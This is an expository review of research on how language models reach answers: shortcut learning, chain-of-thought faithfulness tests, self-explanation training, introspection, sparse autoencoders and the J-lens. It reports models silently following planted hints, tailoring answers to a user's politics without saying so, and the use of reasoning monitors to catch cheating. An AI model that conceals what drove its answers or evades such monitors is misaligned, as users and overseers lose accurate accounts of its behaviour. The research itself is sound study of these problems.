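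Here $\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, measured from the sun, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $GM$ is the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. With two positions as input, a simple readout recovered the force from the network's activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, $R^2$ fell to about 0.9, but the readout recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly.

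A transformer trained to predict can learn something close to Newton's law. But the network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because predictions based on a long record of positions are less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the most accurate network would have chosen the one that fitted ellipses.

The repair also depends on every sun in Liu and colleagues' data having the same gravity. If the suns differed, two positions would give the planet's speed and direction but not how sharply its path bends, so the network would need at least a third position to work out the force. The researchers had to know a good deal about the answer to choose the right restriction.

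### Whether scale and reasoning help

More parameters can help a model learn the right feature, but they do not guarantee it. OLMo 2's trouble with borrowed sentence forms was as bad at 13 billion parameters as at 1 billion. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, by Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, compares chatbot-style models, which process text from left to right, with models that use an encoder to process the whole input at once. The chatbot-style models often focused too much on irrelevant features and performed poorly when conditions changed. They matched or overtook fine-tuned encoder models only at large scale.

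Written reasoning did not overcome the story shortcuts. It raised accuracy by only about six percentage points when a story conflicted with the model's beliefs. The models tested had not gone through the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to train reasoning models. o1-mini had gone through an early form of this training but still subtracted the small kiwis.

Reinforcement learning does not by itself prevent shortcuts either. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, the background-only network would earn 95% of the possible reward on the cow and camel photos. The reward favours the true signal only when the training tasks often include cases where the shortcut fails. Developers can create such cases more easily in programs and simulations than in photographs, which may be one reason reinforcement learning transferred better than imitation in Vashishtha and colleagues' tests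 with hidden numbers.

The most encouraging result for current models is that GPT-6 Astra repaired more than half of the systems in ACED in which the main correlation pointed in the wrong direction. Astra could run experiments to expose false cues, but a model that has to answer from a single photo or story cannot check its guess that way. None of the tests of grammar, stories or irrelevant details described here included a 2026 frontier model.

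### Removing a shortcut

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can change the training data so that it stops working. For example, for each photo of a cow or camel, they can add a copy with the other background and the same label. Each animal then appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background no longer helps to predict the animal. But if the editing leaves a faint outline around every pasted animal, the network may learn to rely on the background only when there is no outline.

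Group-balanced training gives more weight to rare combinations, such as a cow on a beach, without changing the photos. If 9,500 of 10,000 photos follow the usual pattern and 500 break it, counting each of the 500 photos 19 times gives the two groups equal weight in the training loss. With so much weight on so few photos, a large network may memorise them without learning what a cow looks like. Someone also has to label the background of every photo. Neither this method nor editing the photos works on a cue that nobody has noticed, and removing one easy cue may just lead the network to use the next easiest.

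Shaib and colleagues recommend using more varied sentence forms within each subject. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that training on one form of causal question helped much less with the other forms.

In Yamin and colleagues' study, accuracy on the hardest stories rose from 52.1% to 93.2%, without retraining, when the model wrote out each story's causal links and a program used them to answer. This method works when the text states the links, but it made little difference to the extra errors that models made when a story's causes branched or converged.

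## Do the reasons a model gives cause its answers?

Most current language models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text, before they answer. If this text always mentioned what produced the answer, anyone could spot a shortcut by reading it. Researchers mainly check this by planting a cue in the question and seeing whether the text mentions it, or by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

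### The hint test

The hint test measures how often a model's chain of thought acknowledges a cue that changed its answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
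4. Count how many of the chains of thought behind those switches acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and switches to the hinted option on 24 of them. If its reasoning mentions the professor in 6 of the 24, then

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all switches}} = \frac{6}{24} = 25\%$$

In the other 18 cases, the text argues for the wrong option without mentioning the professor. The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so researchers know one real cause of the switch. But any extra sentence might have moved some of the answers to the same option. If that was true of 6 answers, their chains of thought had no influence from the hint to mention, and the rate could be as high as 6/18, or 33%.

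Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was to make option A the right answer in every worked example at the start of the prompt. Models followed such cues but did not mention them in their explanations.

Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

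Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and the same six kinds of hint. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B scored 56.3% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0%, though both have 32 billion parameters.

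Acknowledgment rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a hint about their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5% of switches, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a stolen answer key in 79.4%. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints, which suggests that rates measured with one set of hints don't reliably predict rates with another.

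A model with a high acknowledgment rate can still often follow hints without acknowledging them, because the rate covers only the questions on which a hint changed its answer. In Young's test, Qwen3.5-27B and Seed-1.6-Flash answered the same 2,490 hinted questions. Qwen switched its answer on 1,308 of them and acknowledged the hint in 68.3% of those cases, while Seed switched on 612 and acknowledged it in 39.7%. Qwen therefore followed a hint without acknowledging it about 415 times, slightly more than Seed's total of about 369, despite its much higher rate.

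Young also searched for words such as "professor" in both the chain of thought and the final answer shown to the user. He found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap could also arise without suppression, since the prompt asked for one option and there is little reason to discuss a hint in a short answer. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually miss the hint's role.

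### How the grader changes the result

It can be hard to judge whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Suppose a model writes, "The professor says B. Let me check. The enzyme is inactive in acid, so B is right." The text mentions the professor's opinion but does not present it as a reason for the answer.

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), graded the same 10,276 switches in three ways. The overall faithfulness rate was 74.4% using a list of text patterns, 82.6% when three language models also judged the cases the patterns missed, and 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint.

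The disagreement was largest for the professor's opinion, where the combined grader counted the text as faithful in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. The two agreed on 56.5% of these cases, compared with about 54% expected by chance at those rates. In 883 of the 885 cases where they disagreed, only the combined grader counted the text as faithful.

The choice of grader also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the combined grader and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moved from ninth to third. A faithfulness ranking therefore means little unless the same grader scored every model, and even then another grader might order the models differently. All three graders judged only the text, so they could not check whether a sentence that credits the professor reflects what happened inside the network.

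### Cues from tools and images

An AI agent often retrieves emails, files or web pages with tools, so a cue may come from these rather than from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested this with 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, a user asks about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives material that reveals the user's politics. Among answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer.

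All 15 models stated this decision less often when the material came from a tool than when the same words came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a chain of emails, than when a summary spelled it out. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and messages by at most 7 points.

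Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by chance. Each question had two opposing sides, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's side, depending on how the cue arrived. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model stayed uncommitted without a cue. Still, if a model ignored the emails and happened to pick the user's side, the preference hadn't influenced its answer, so there was no influence to report.

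Images pose a similar problem. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (2025), Balasubramanian and colleagues planted cues in the text and pictures they gave to vision-language models. The models, including those trained specifically to reason, rarely mentioned subtle cues in the pictures. They mentioned explicit cues in the text more often.

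### Editing the reasoning

The hint test is used to find causes that the text leaves out, but it does not show whether the reasons in the text helped produce the answer. To test that, researchers change the reasoning and let the model answer again.

Suppose a model is asked the cost of 12 cinema tickets at £4 each and one drink at £5. It writes "12 × 4 = 48", then "48 + 5 = 53", and answers 53. A researcher could change both 48s to 58, delete the text after the second one, and let the model continue. If the model now answers 63, its answer depends on the written figure. If it still answers 53, it has either corrected the mistake or worked out the total without using the text. The researcher could also cut the reasoning after the first step. If the model always gives the same answer without the remaining steps, those steps were not needed.

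Lanham and colleagues (2023) truncated, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied a great deal between tasks. Edits can produce text that the model would never have written, so Tutek and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted the model's parameters to make it unlearn the content of one reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. This tests whether the model relies on the knowledge in that step, although unlearning one fact may damage others.

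Neither truncation nor unlearning gives a full picture of models that people can reach only through a company's interface. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, therefore used a test that needs no access to a model's internals, and applied it to 16 models. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the model each sentence alone to see whether it gave the original answer, which they call sufficiency. Their score is

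$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

so it is highest when every step matters and no single step is enough. The table gives some results for school maths problems.

| Model | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5 | 6.7 | 0.863 |
| o4-mini | 87.5 | 1.7 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8 | 88.7 | 0.005 |
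| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 | 0.001 |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if it has a low score and does not improve accuracy. Almost no single sentence of Kimi's reasoning was necessary, but the reasoning was not decorative, because Kimi solved 96% of the maths problems when it could reason first and 2% when it had to answer directly.

Low necessity may just mean that the text repeats itself. If someone deletes "12 × 4 = 48" from the cinema example, the next line still contains 48. One of Basu and Chakraborty's own experiments fits this explanation, because removing a step had more effect when the remaining steps did not all support the same answer. Removing a step changed Claude's answer 3% of the time when a film review contained a single cue, and 35% of the time when it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story.

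The high scores are also hard to interpret. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, o4-mini gave its original answer from a single sentence only 1.6% of the time, though random guessing would have matched it about half the time. Many of the changes were therefore probably missing or unreadable answers rather than real reversals. This weakens Basu and Chakraborty's claim that o4-mini's reasoning is genuine on nearly every task, and their broader claim that genuine reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

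A correct answer is not a reliable sign of faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared the earlier steps that each step logically needs with the steps that the model's predictions depended on. A mismatch was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was correct.

A model's activations may be better evidence of unfaithful reasoning than its text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from how activations change across layers and over the course of the text. On Qwen3, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 over five datasets, compared with 0.575 for a language model that read the same reasoning. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier would still be wrong about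 a quarter of the time if faithful and unfaithful reasoning were equally common.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning often diverges from the computation behind its answer, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of the model. This worried them because about a quarter of the 1,000 recent papers they examined treated chains of thought as a way to interpret models, including in medicine and law. They don't object to using chains of thought, but they want researchers to check them with interventions, such as activation patching, before treating them as explanations.

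Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text can list everything that affected an answer. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write that an enzyme is inactive in acid, and that sentence might then lead it to answer B. Editing the sentence would change the answer, so the sentence is a cause of the answer.

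This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it does not make the omission harmless. On Woodward's account, an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. The sentence about the enzyme helps show what the model would have answered if it had written something else. It does not indicate that the model would have chosen another option if the professor had said nothing, which is what a user most needs to know.

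Others defend chains of thought as a way to monitor models, which is a less demanding use than explanation. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal cheating that its actions alone do not. A model can use a simple hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down, but a long plan is harder to carry out without written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires such reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore be good evidence of a complicated scheme even if it is poor evidence of a small bias. Barez and colleagues could accept this, since a monitor only has to flag a problem, not describe the whole computation.

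### Carrying the one

A model can also explain an answer after giving it. Such an explanation cannot have caused the answer, so it is faithful only if it correctly describes what caused the answer. Anthropic's 2025 circuit work includes a simple case in which the model's explanation was incorrect.

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the calculation with attribution graphs, which map how features in the network lead to an output. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path places the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

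When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method that children learn at school, but the graph did not show the model using it.

The mismatch is easy to understand from how the model learned. Training to predict text rewarded it for correct sums by any method, and separately for explanations like those that people write. Nothing in that training compared the explanation with the calculation. The model may have had no information about its own method that it could put into words, so it need not have been hiding anything. One example cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a model can give a correct answer and explain it with a valid method that it did not use.

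### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly because their training doesn't reward them for describing themselves accurately, developers could add that reward. An early attempt, Causal Self-Talk (2022), trained an agent in a simulated 3D environment to build a causal model of itself. The agent learned to send messages to itself across time, which people could read as explanations. Because the messages also influenced what the agent did, people could use them to control it. This approach makes an explanation faithful by having it influence behavior, but the agent was far simpler than a language model, and its designers could choose the subject of its messages in advance.

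For a language model, the difficulty is to find the true causes to train on. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, introduced a method called CHIVE that finds them by running experiments on prompts:

1. Collect 30 responses from the model to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
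3. Have an investigating agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new responses to each version, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate judge check how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

A user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number from 0 up to but not including 1 by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the rounded number is from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it was between 2 and 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

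The other edits help to narrow down the cause.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the mistake (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| Show the function without the rest of the code | 93 |
| Add a comment explaining what `max` and `min` do | 73 |
| Rename the inputs `upper` and `lower` | 57 |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43 |
| Rename them `range` and `offset` | 20 |
| Rename only `max` | 17 |
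| Rename only `min` | 7 |
| Rename them `a` and `b` | 3 |

Gemma made the mistake mainly when both names suggested the ends of a range, even though the code did not use them that way. This is a shortcut, since `max` usually means the largest possible value. In its written explanation, the agent rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code. But asking for bugs halved the mistakes, so the names cannot fully explain them. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They therefore rely on the experiments, which they turn into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They count a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15.

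They first used these claims to test interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. Its AUROC was 0.814, which is the chance that it gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5. When it could also use sparse autoencoders or either of two tools that describe activations in words, it did no better, and its AUROC was between 0.808 and 0.812.

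The tools often detected both the cue and the behaviour but almost never the link between them. The output of one tool included the causal relation for only 3 of 479 true claims. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to explain ordinary behaviour by reading activations alone. It is not evidence against activation patching, which the researchers excluded because an intervention could come close to running the experiment the test is about.

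### Predicting a change is easier than explaining it

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on tens of thousands of examples to judge claims about their own behaviour. None of the examples targeted the hint test. After training, they asked each model whether removing a hint would change its answer. Opus 4.8, acting as an outside reader, judged the same transcripts. Half of the answers in each test depended on the hint, so guessing would score 50%. The percentages below are calculated from the error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report.

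| Model and hint | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50 | 65 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59 | 72 | 79.5 |

Training transferred to the hint test in every case, which is more than earlier work of this kind had shown. The improvement was uneven, though, and the larger model still rarely reported that a hint had affected its answer. After training, it reported this effect in only 11% of the cases where a user's opinion had changed its answer.

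Predicting the effect of a given edit is less useful than explaining an answer, because anyone who can think of the edit can run it. An open-ended explanation could point to a cause that nobody had considered. The researchers trained the same models to write such explanations and then asked them why they had given an answer. The larger model's accuracy at naming the hint as a cause only when it had changed the answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus at 0.64. The smaller model learned to name hints almost indiscriminately. It named the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of cases where it had not.

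When other models tried to predict what an edit would do, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones by being specific, confident and often wrong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, self-explanations helped on average. That paper used decisions about neat tables of data, while CHIVE uses odd behaviour in long conversations, which has many more possible causes for an explanation to get wrong.

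### Privileged access

A model may predict its own behaviour well only because it has learned what it tends to do, which an outside observer could also learn. A model has privileged access if it can predict or explain its own behaviour better than outside observers can. Researchers test for this by training two models on the same data about the first model's behaviour. If both learn equally well in general but the first does better on this task, that suggests it has information the second lacks.

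Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. In both directions, the outside model predicted as well as the model the claims were about. Testing both directions matters because one model could otherwise predict better just by being the better learner.

Other studies have found privileged access. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, although not in the hint test. Li and colleagues (2025) found an advantage in the hint test, using the same pair of models as Karvonen and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues cannot explain why the two results differ, but they suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model facing many kinds of behaviour needs more training before its private information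 becomes useful.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a much larger advantage. The study added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about what the model had done or would do, such as whether it had given in to a user's opinion. The observer uses the same network as the assistant it describes. On five new tests, which also covered lying and cheating on coding tasks, it reached an average AUROC of 0.907. Two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, reached only 0.684 and 0.647 after training on the same data about Qwen.

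That gap may be partly due to the outside models themselves. Another outside model scored 0.828 without this training, just by reading the transcripts, so the two trained ones did surprisingly badly. They may already have been poor at the task, or the training may have suited them less. The researchers also ran the comparison in only one direction, with Qwen as the model to predict. They acknowledge that the observer may be modelling the assistant's behaviour without reporting anything about its internal states.

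In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested models' reports about their internal states more directly. He took a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In successful trials, the model answered yes and named something close to the concept, such as loudness or shouting for text in capital letters. The conversation did not mention the concept, so an outside reader could not have guessed it from the prompt.

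The best model noticed the planted concept in only about 20% of trials, and describing how several features combined to produce an answer is much harder. Still, the experiment suggests a stricter test of trained self-explanations. Researchers could change an internal state that affects an answer but isn't revealed in the text, then ask the model which change made the difference. They could ask the same question of an outside model that has trained on the same data and sees the same transcript.

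## Do trained networks have separable parts with stable meanings?

Models often leave out or misreport the causes of their answers, so researchers also look for those causes inside the network. The quality of an explanation based on a network's parts depends on how separable those parts are and how stable their meanings are. In the gas grill model, the variables had explicit meanings and the equations were modular, but the parts of a trained network may have neither property.

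A network could have separable parts or stable meanings without having both. A feature might mean the same thing in every sentence but be hard to separate from the rest of the network because hundreds of computations depend on it. A separable group of neurons might do something nobody can name.

### One feature for several languages

In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet into features. One feature was active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active when the model received a photograph of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers.

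In its 2025 circuit work, Anthropic found something similar for a whole computation. It asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, and other features determined the language of the answer. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms changed the answer in all three languages. The model also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did, which somewhat supports the idea that scale leads to more general representations.

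Researchers chose these examples because they were clear. They show that a feature *can* keep its meaning across languages and even across kinds of data, but not how many features do.

### Training the autoencoder again

If features are a network's real units, two autoencoders that start from different random parameters should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

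Two features counted as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most 46 degrees). This had to be true of both the directions that detect the features and those that rebuild the activations. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two runs shared 42% of their features. Even after nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had appeared in no other run.

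Many of the features found in only one run were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other run responded to fragments of letters inside longer words. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, but larger autoencoders reduced it, so adding features does not bring researchers closer to a single correct list.

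Changing the size of the autoencoder can also change what a feature means. A general feature in a small autoencoder may split into several specific ones in a larger one. Paulo and Belrose cite a case with one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" feature can keep the general one from becoming active on "lion", so anyone who took the general feature to mean "starts with L" would wrongly predict that it is active on that word. Leask and colleagues (2025) split features further by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

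Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that disappear between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. For each feature in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a similar feature. The share averaged about 0.75, and most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Agreement was much higher than on Llama 3, but the model and autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

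Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some of the stable features, the ones that reappeared, and compared the effect with switching off four times as many unstable features. They used more unstable features because those are active less often. Switching off the stable features still worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or a few letters within a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

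Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Suppose a network represents colours as points around a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might learn features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn features at 60, 180 and 300. The closest pairs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature in the first set counts as matching any in the second. Yet both sets cover the same plane and can reconstruct any colour in it.

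A claim about a region of activation space may therefore be reliable even when a claim about one feature within it is not. A feature's name does not help us tell whether a claim about it is reliable, because autoencoders can produce features with plausible descriptions even for networks with random parameters, as Gerasimov and colleagues note.

### Autoencoders against a simple probe

Features can be useful without being unique. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared classifiers that used autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. They then tested both on kinds of requests that were absent from the training data.

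The probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of requests. The classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the new requests, where a feature with a stable meaning should have helped most. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

The result counts against the autoencoder more than against the network. The probe succeeded, so the activations contained a direction that tracked harmful intent across different kinds of requests, but the autoencoder had no dedicated feature for it. However, the probe required someone to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. Autoencoders are meant to reveal features that nobody has thought of, and this task did not test that.

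### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from words instead of unnamed features. For every token in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

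Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$. A small change to them affects the final layer at that position and all later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a set of activations by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, gives a ranked list of words. Because $J_\ell$ is an average over many contexts, a direction that leads to "spider" in only one odd context has little effect on it. The direction found for "spider" therefore tends to make the model output "spider" in many contexts.

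To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped them. If two words' directions are at right angles and an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap changes it to 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6. In a Chinese prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "long" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

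On 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, such as "spider" in a question whose answer is "8", swapping that step for another produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The intermediate word and the answer were probably separate steps, because swapping the word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" worked only because it resembled the direction for "8".

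Another experiment tests explicit semantics more directly. If the direction for France has one definite meaning, replacing it with the direction for China should change the answer to any question about the country. The swap did change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may store small numbers in a form that does not match the words for them, or calculate with them in some other way.

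### Where a meaning stops applying

The most revealing results are those where a swap had no effect. In one experiment, researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
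| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

In a structural causal model, setting the variable "language" to French would change everything that depends on it. Here the model answered questions as if the passage were French but kept writing in Spanish. It must have represented the passage's language in at least two forms, and the J-lens direction controlled only one. "Spanish" is a fair name for the direction, but the direction is not the model's only variable for the passage's language.

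Gurnee and colleagues found the same division in a task on line length. The model could break a line in about the right place without any number appearing in the J-lens. When they asked it for the number of characters, number words appeared there. Swapping those words changed its answer from 46 to 65 but didn't affect where it broke the line.

The researchers call the set of activations made from a few of these directions the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work without awareness and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference with adjusting one's posture, which people do without noticing, and planning a shopping trip, which they can describe. In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 word directions are usually active at a time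 in the middle layers. They account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations but have a disproportionate effect. The researchers split representations of unspoken intermediate steps into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed 61% of answers. Swapping the outside part changed 28%, and only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space fixed.

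Gurnee and colleagues mean less by the name than it may suggest. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and they do not claim that a language model contains the separate, specialised processors that the theory describes in brains. Information also passes through a transformer's layers once per token, whereas brain areas keep sending signals back and forth.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding a landmark but point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Its directions use the same units as everything else in the model, whereas the commentators expect the brain to have cells specialised for a global workspace.

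In the same set of commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. This matters because few outsiders can examine Claude's activations. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate steps in a shared form, but he regards the J-lens as only an approximation to that form. The J-lens has one direction per token, so it has no single direction for "prompt injection", and a number such as twenty-two may take several tokens. He also found that on some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, which makes those cases harder to interpret.

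A list of words also leaves out how the words relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct fact or a confused one. Greff and colleagues described this binding problem with red apples and green pears, and Gurnee and colleagues list it among the limits of their method.

### Measuring modularity

To test whether part of a network is a module, researchers can remove it, for example by setting its activations to zero, and compare the damage to its supposed task with the damage to other tasks:

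$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{increase in loss on its own task}}{\text{increase in loss on other tasks}}$$

A group of neurons can look like a module for French only because French is easier to disrupt than other kinds of text. For example, removing a group might raise the loss by 0.6 on French text and by 0.1 on computer code, giving a selectivity (the ratio of the two increases) of 6. If removing the same number of random neurons raises the losses by 0.3 and 0.05, the selectivity is also 6, so the group is important but not specialised for French. A convincing result therefore needs a random control, and ideally a second group whose removal affects code much more than French.

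AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging to find the units in 18 language models that responded more to sentences than to meaningless strings. Removing these units badly damaged performance on language tasks, while removing random units as a control did not. They found similar groups of units for reasoning and for social understanding in some models but not in others. So language models have functional clusters, but these may not correspond to the abilities people have names for.

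Modules should also be reusable. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) searched for the weights that a network needed for each part of a task. In one case, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. It could have used one adding circuit for both pairs, but it largely learned a separate circuit for each. Correcting a mistake in one circuit would therefore leave the same mistake in the other.

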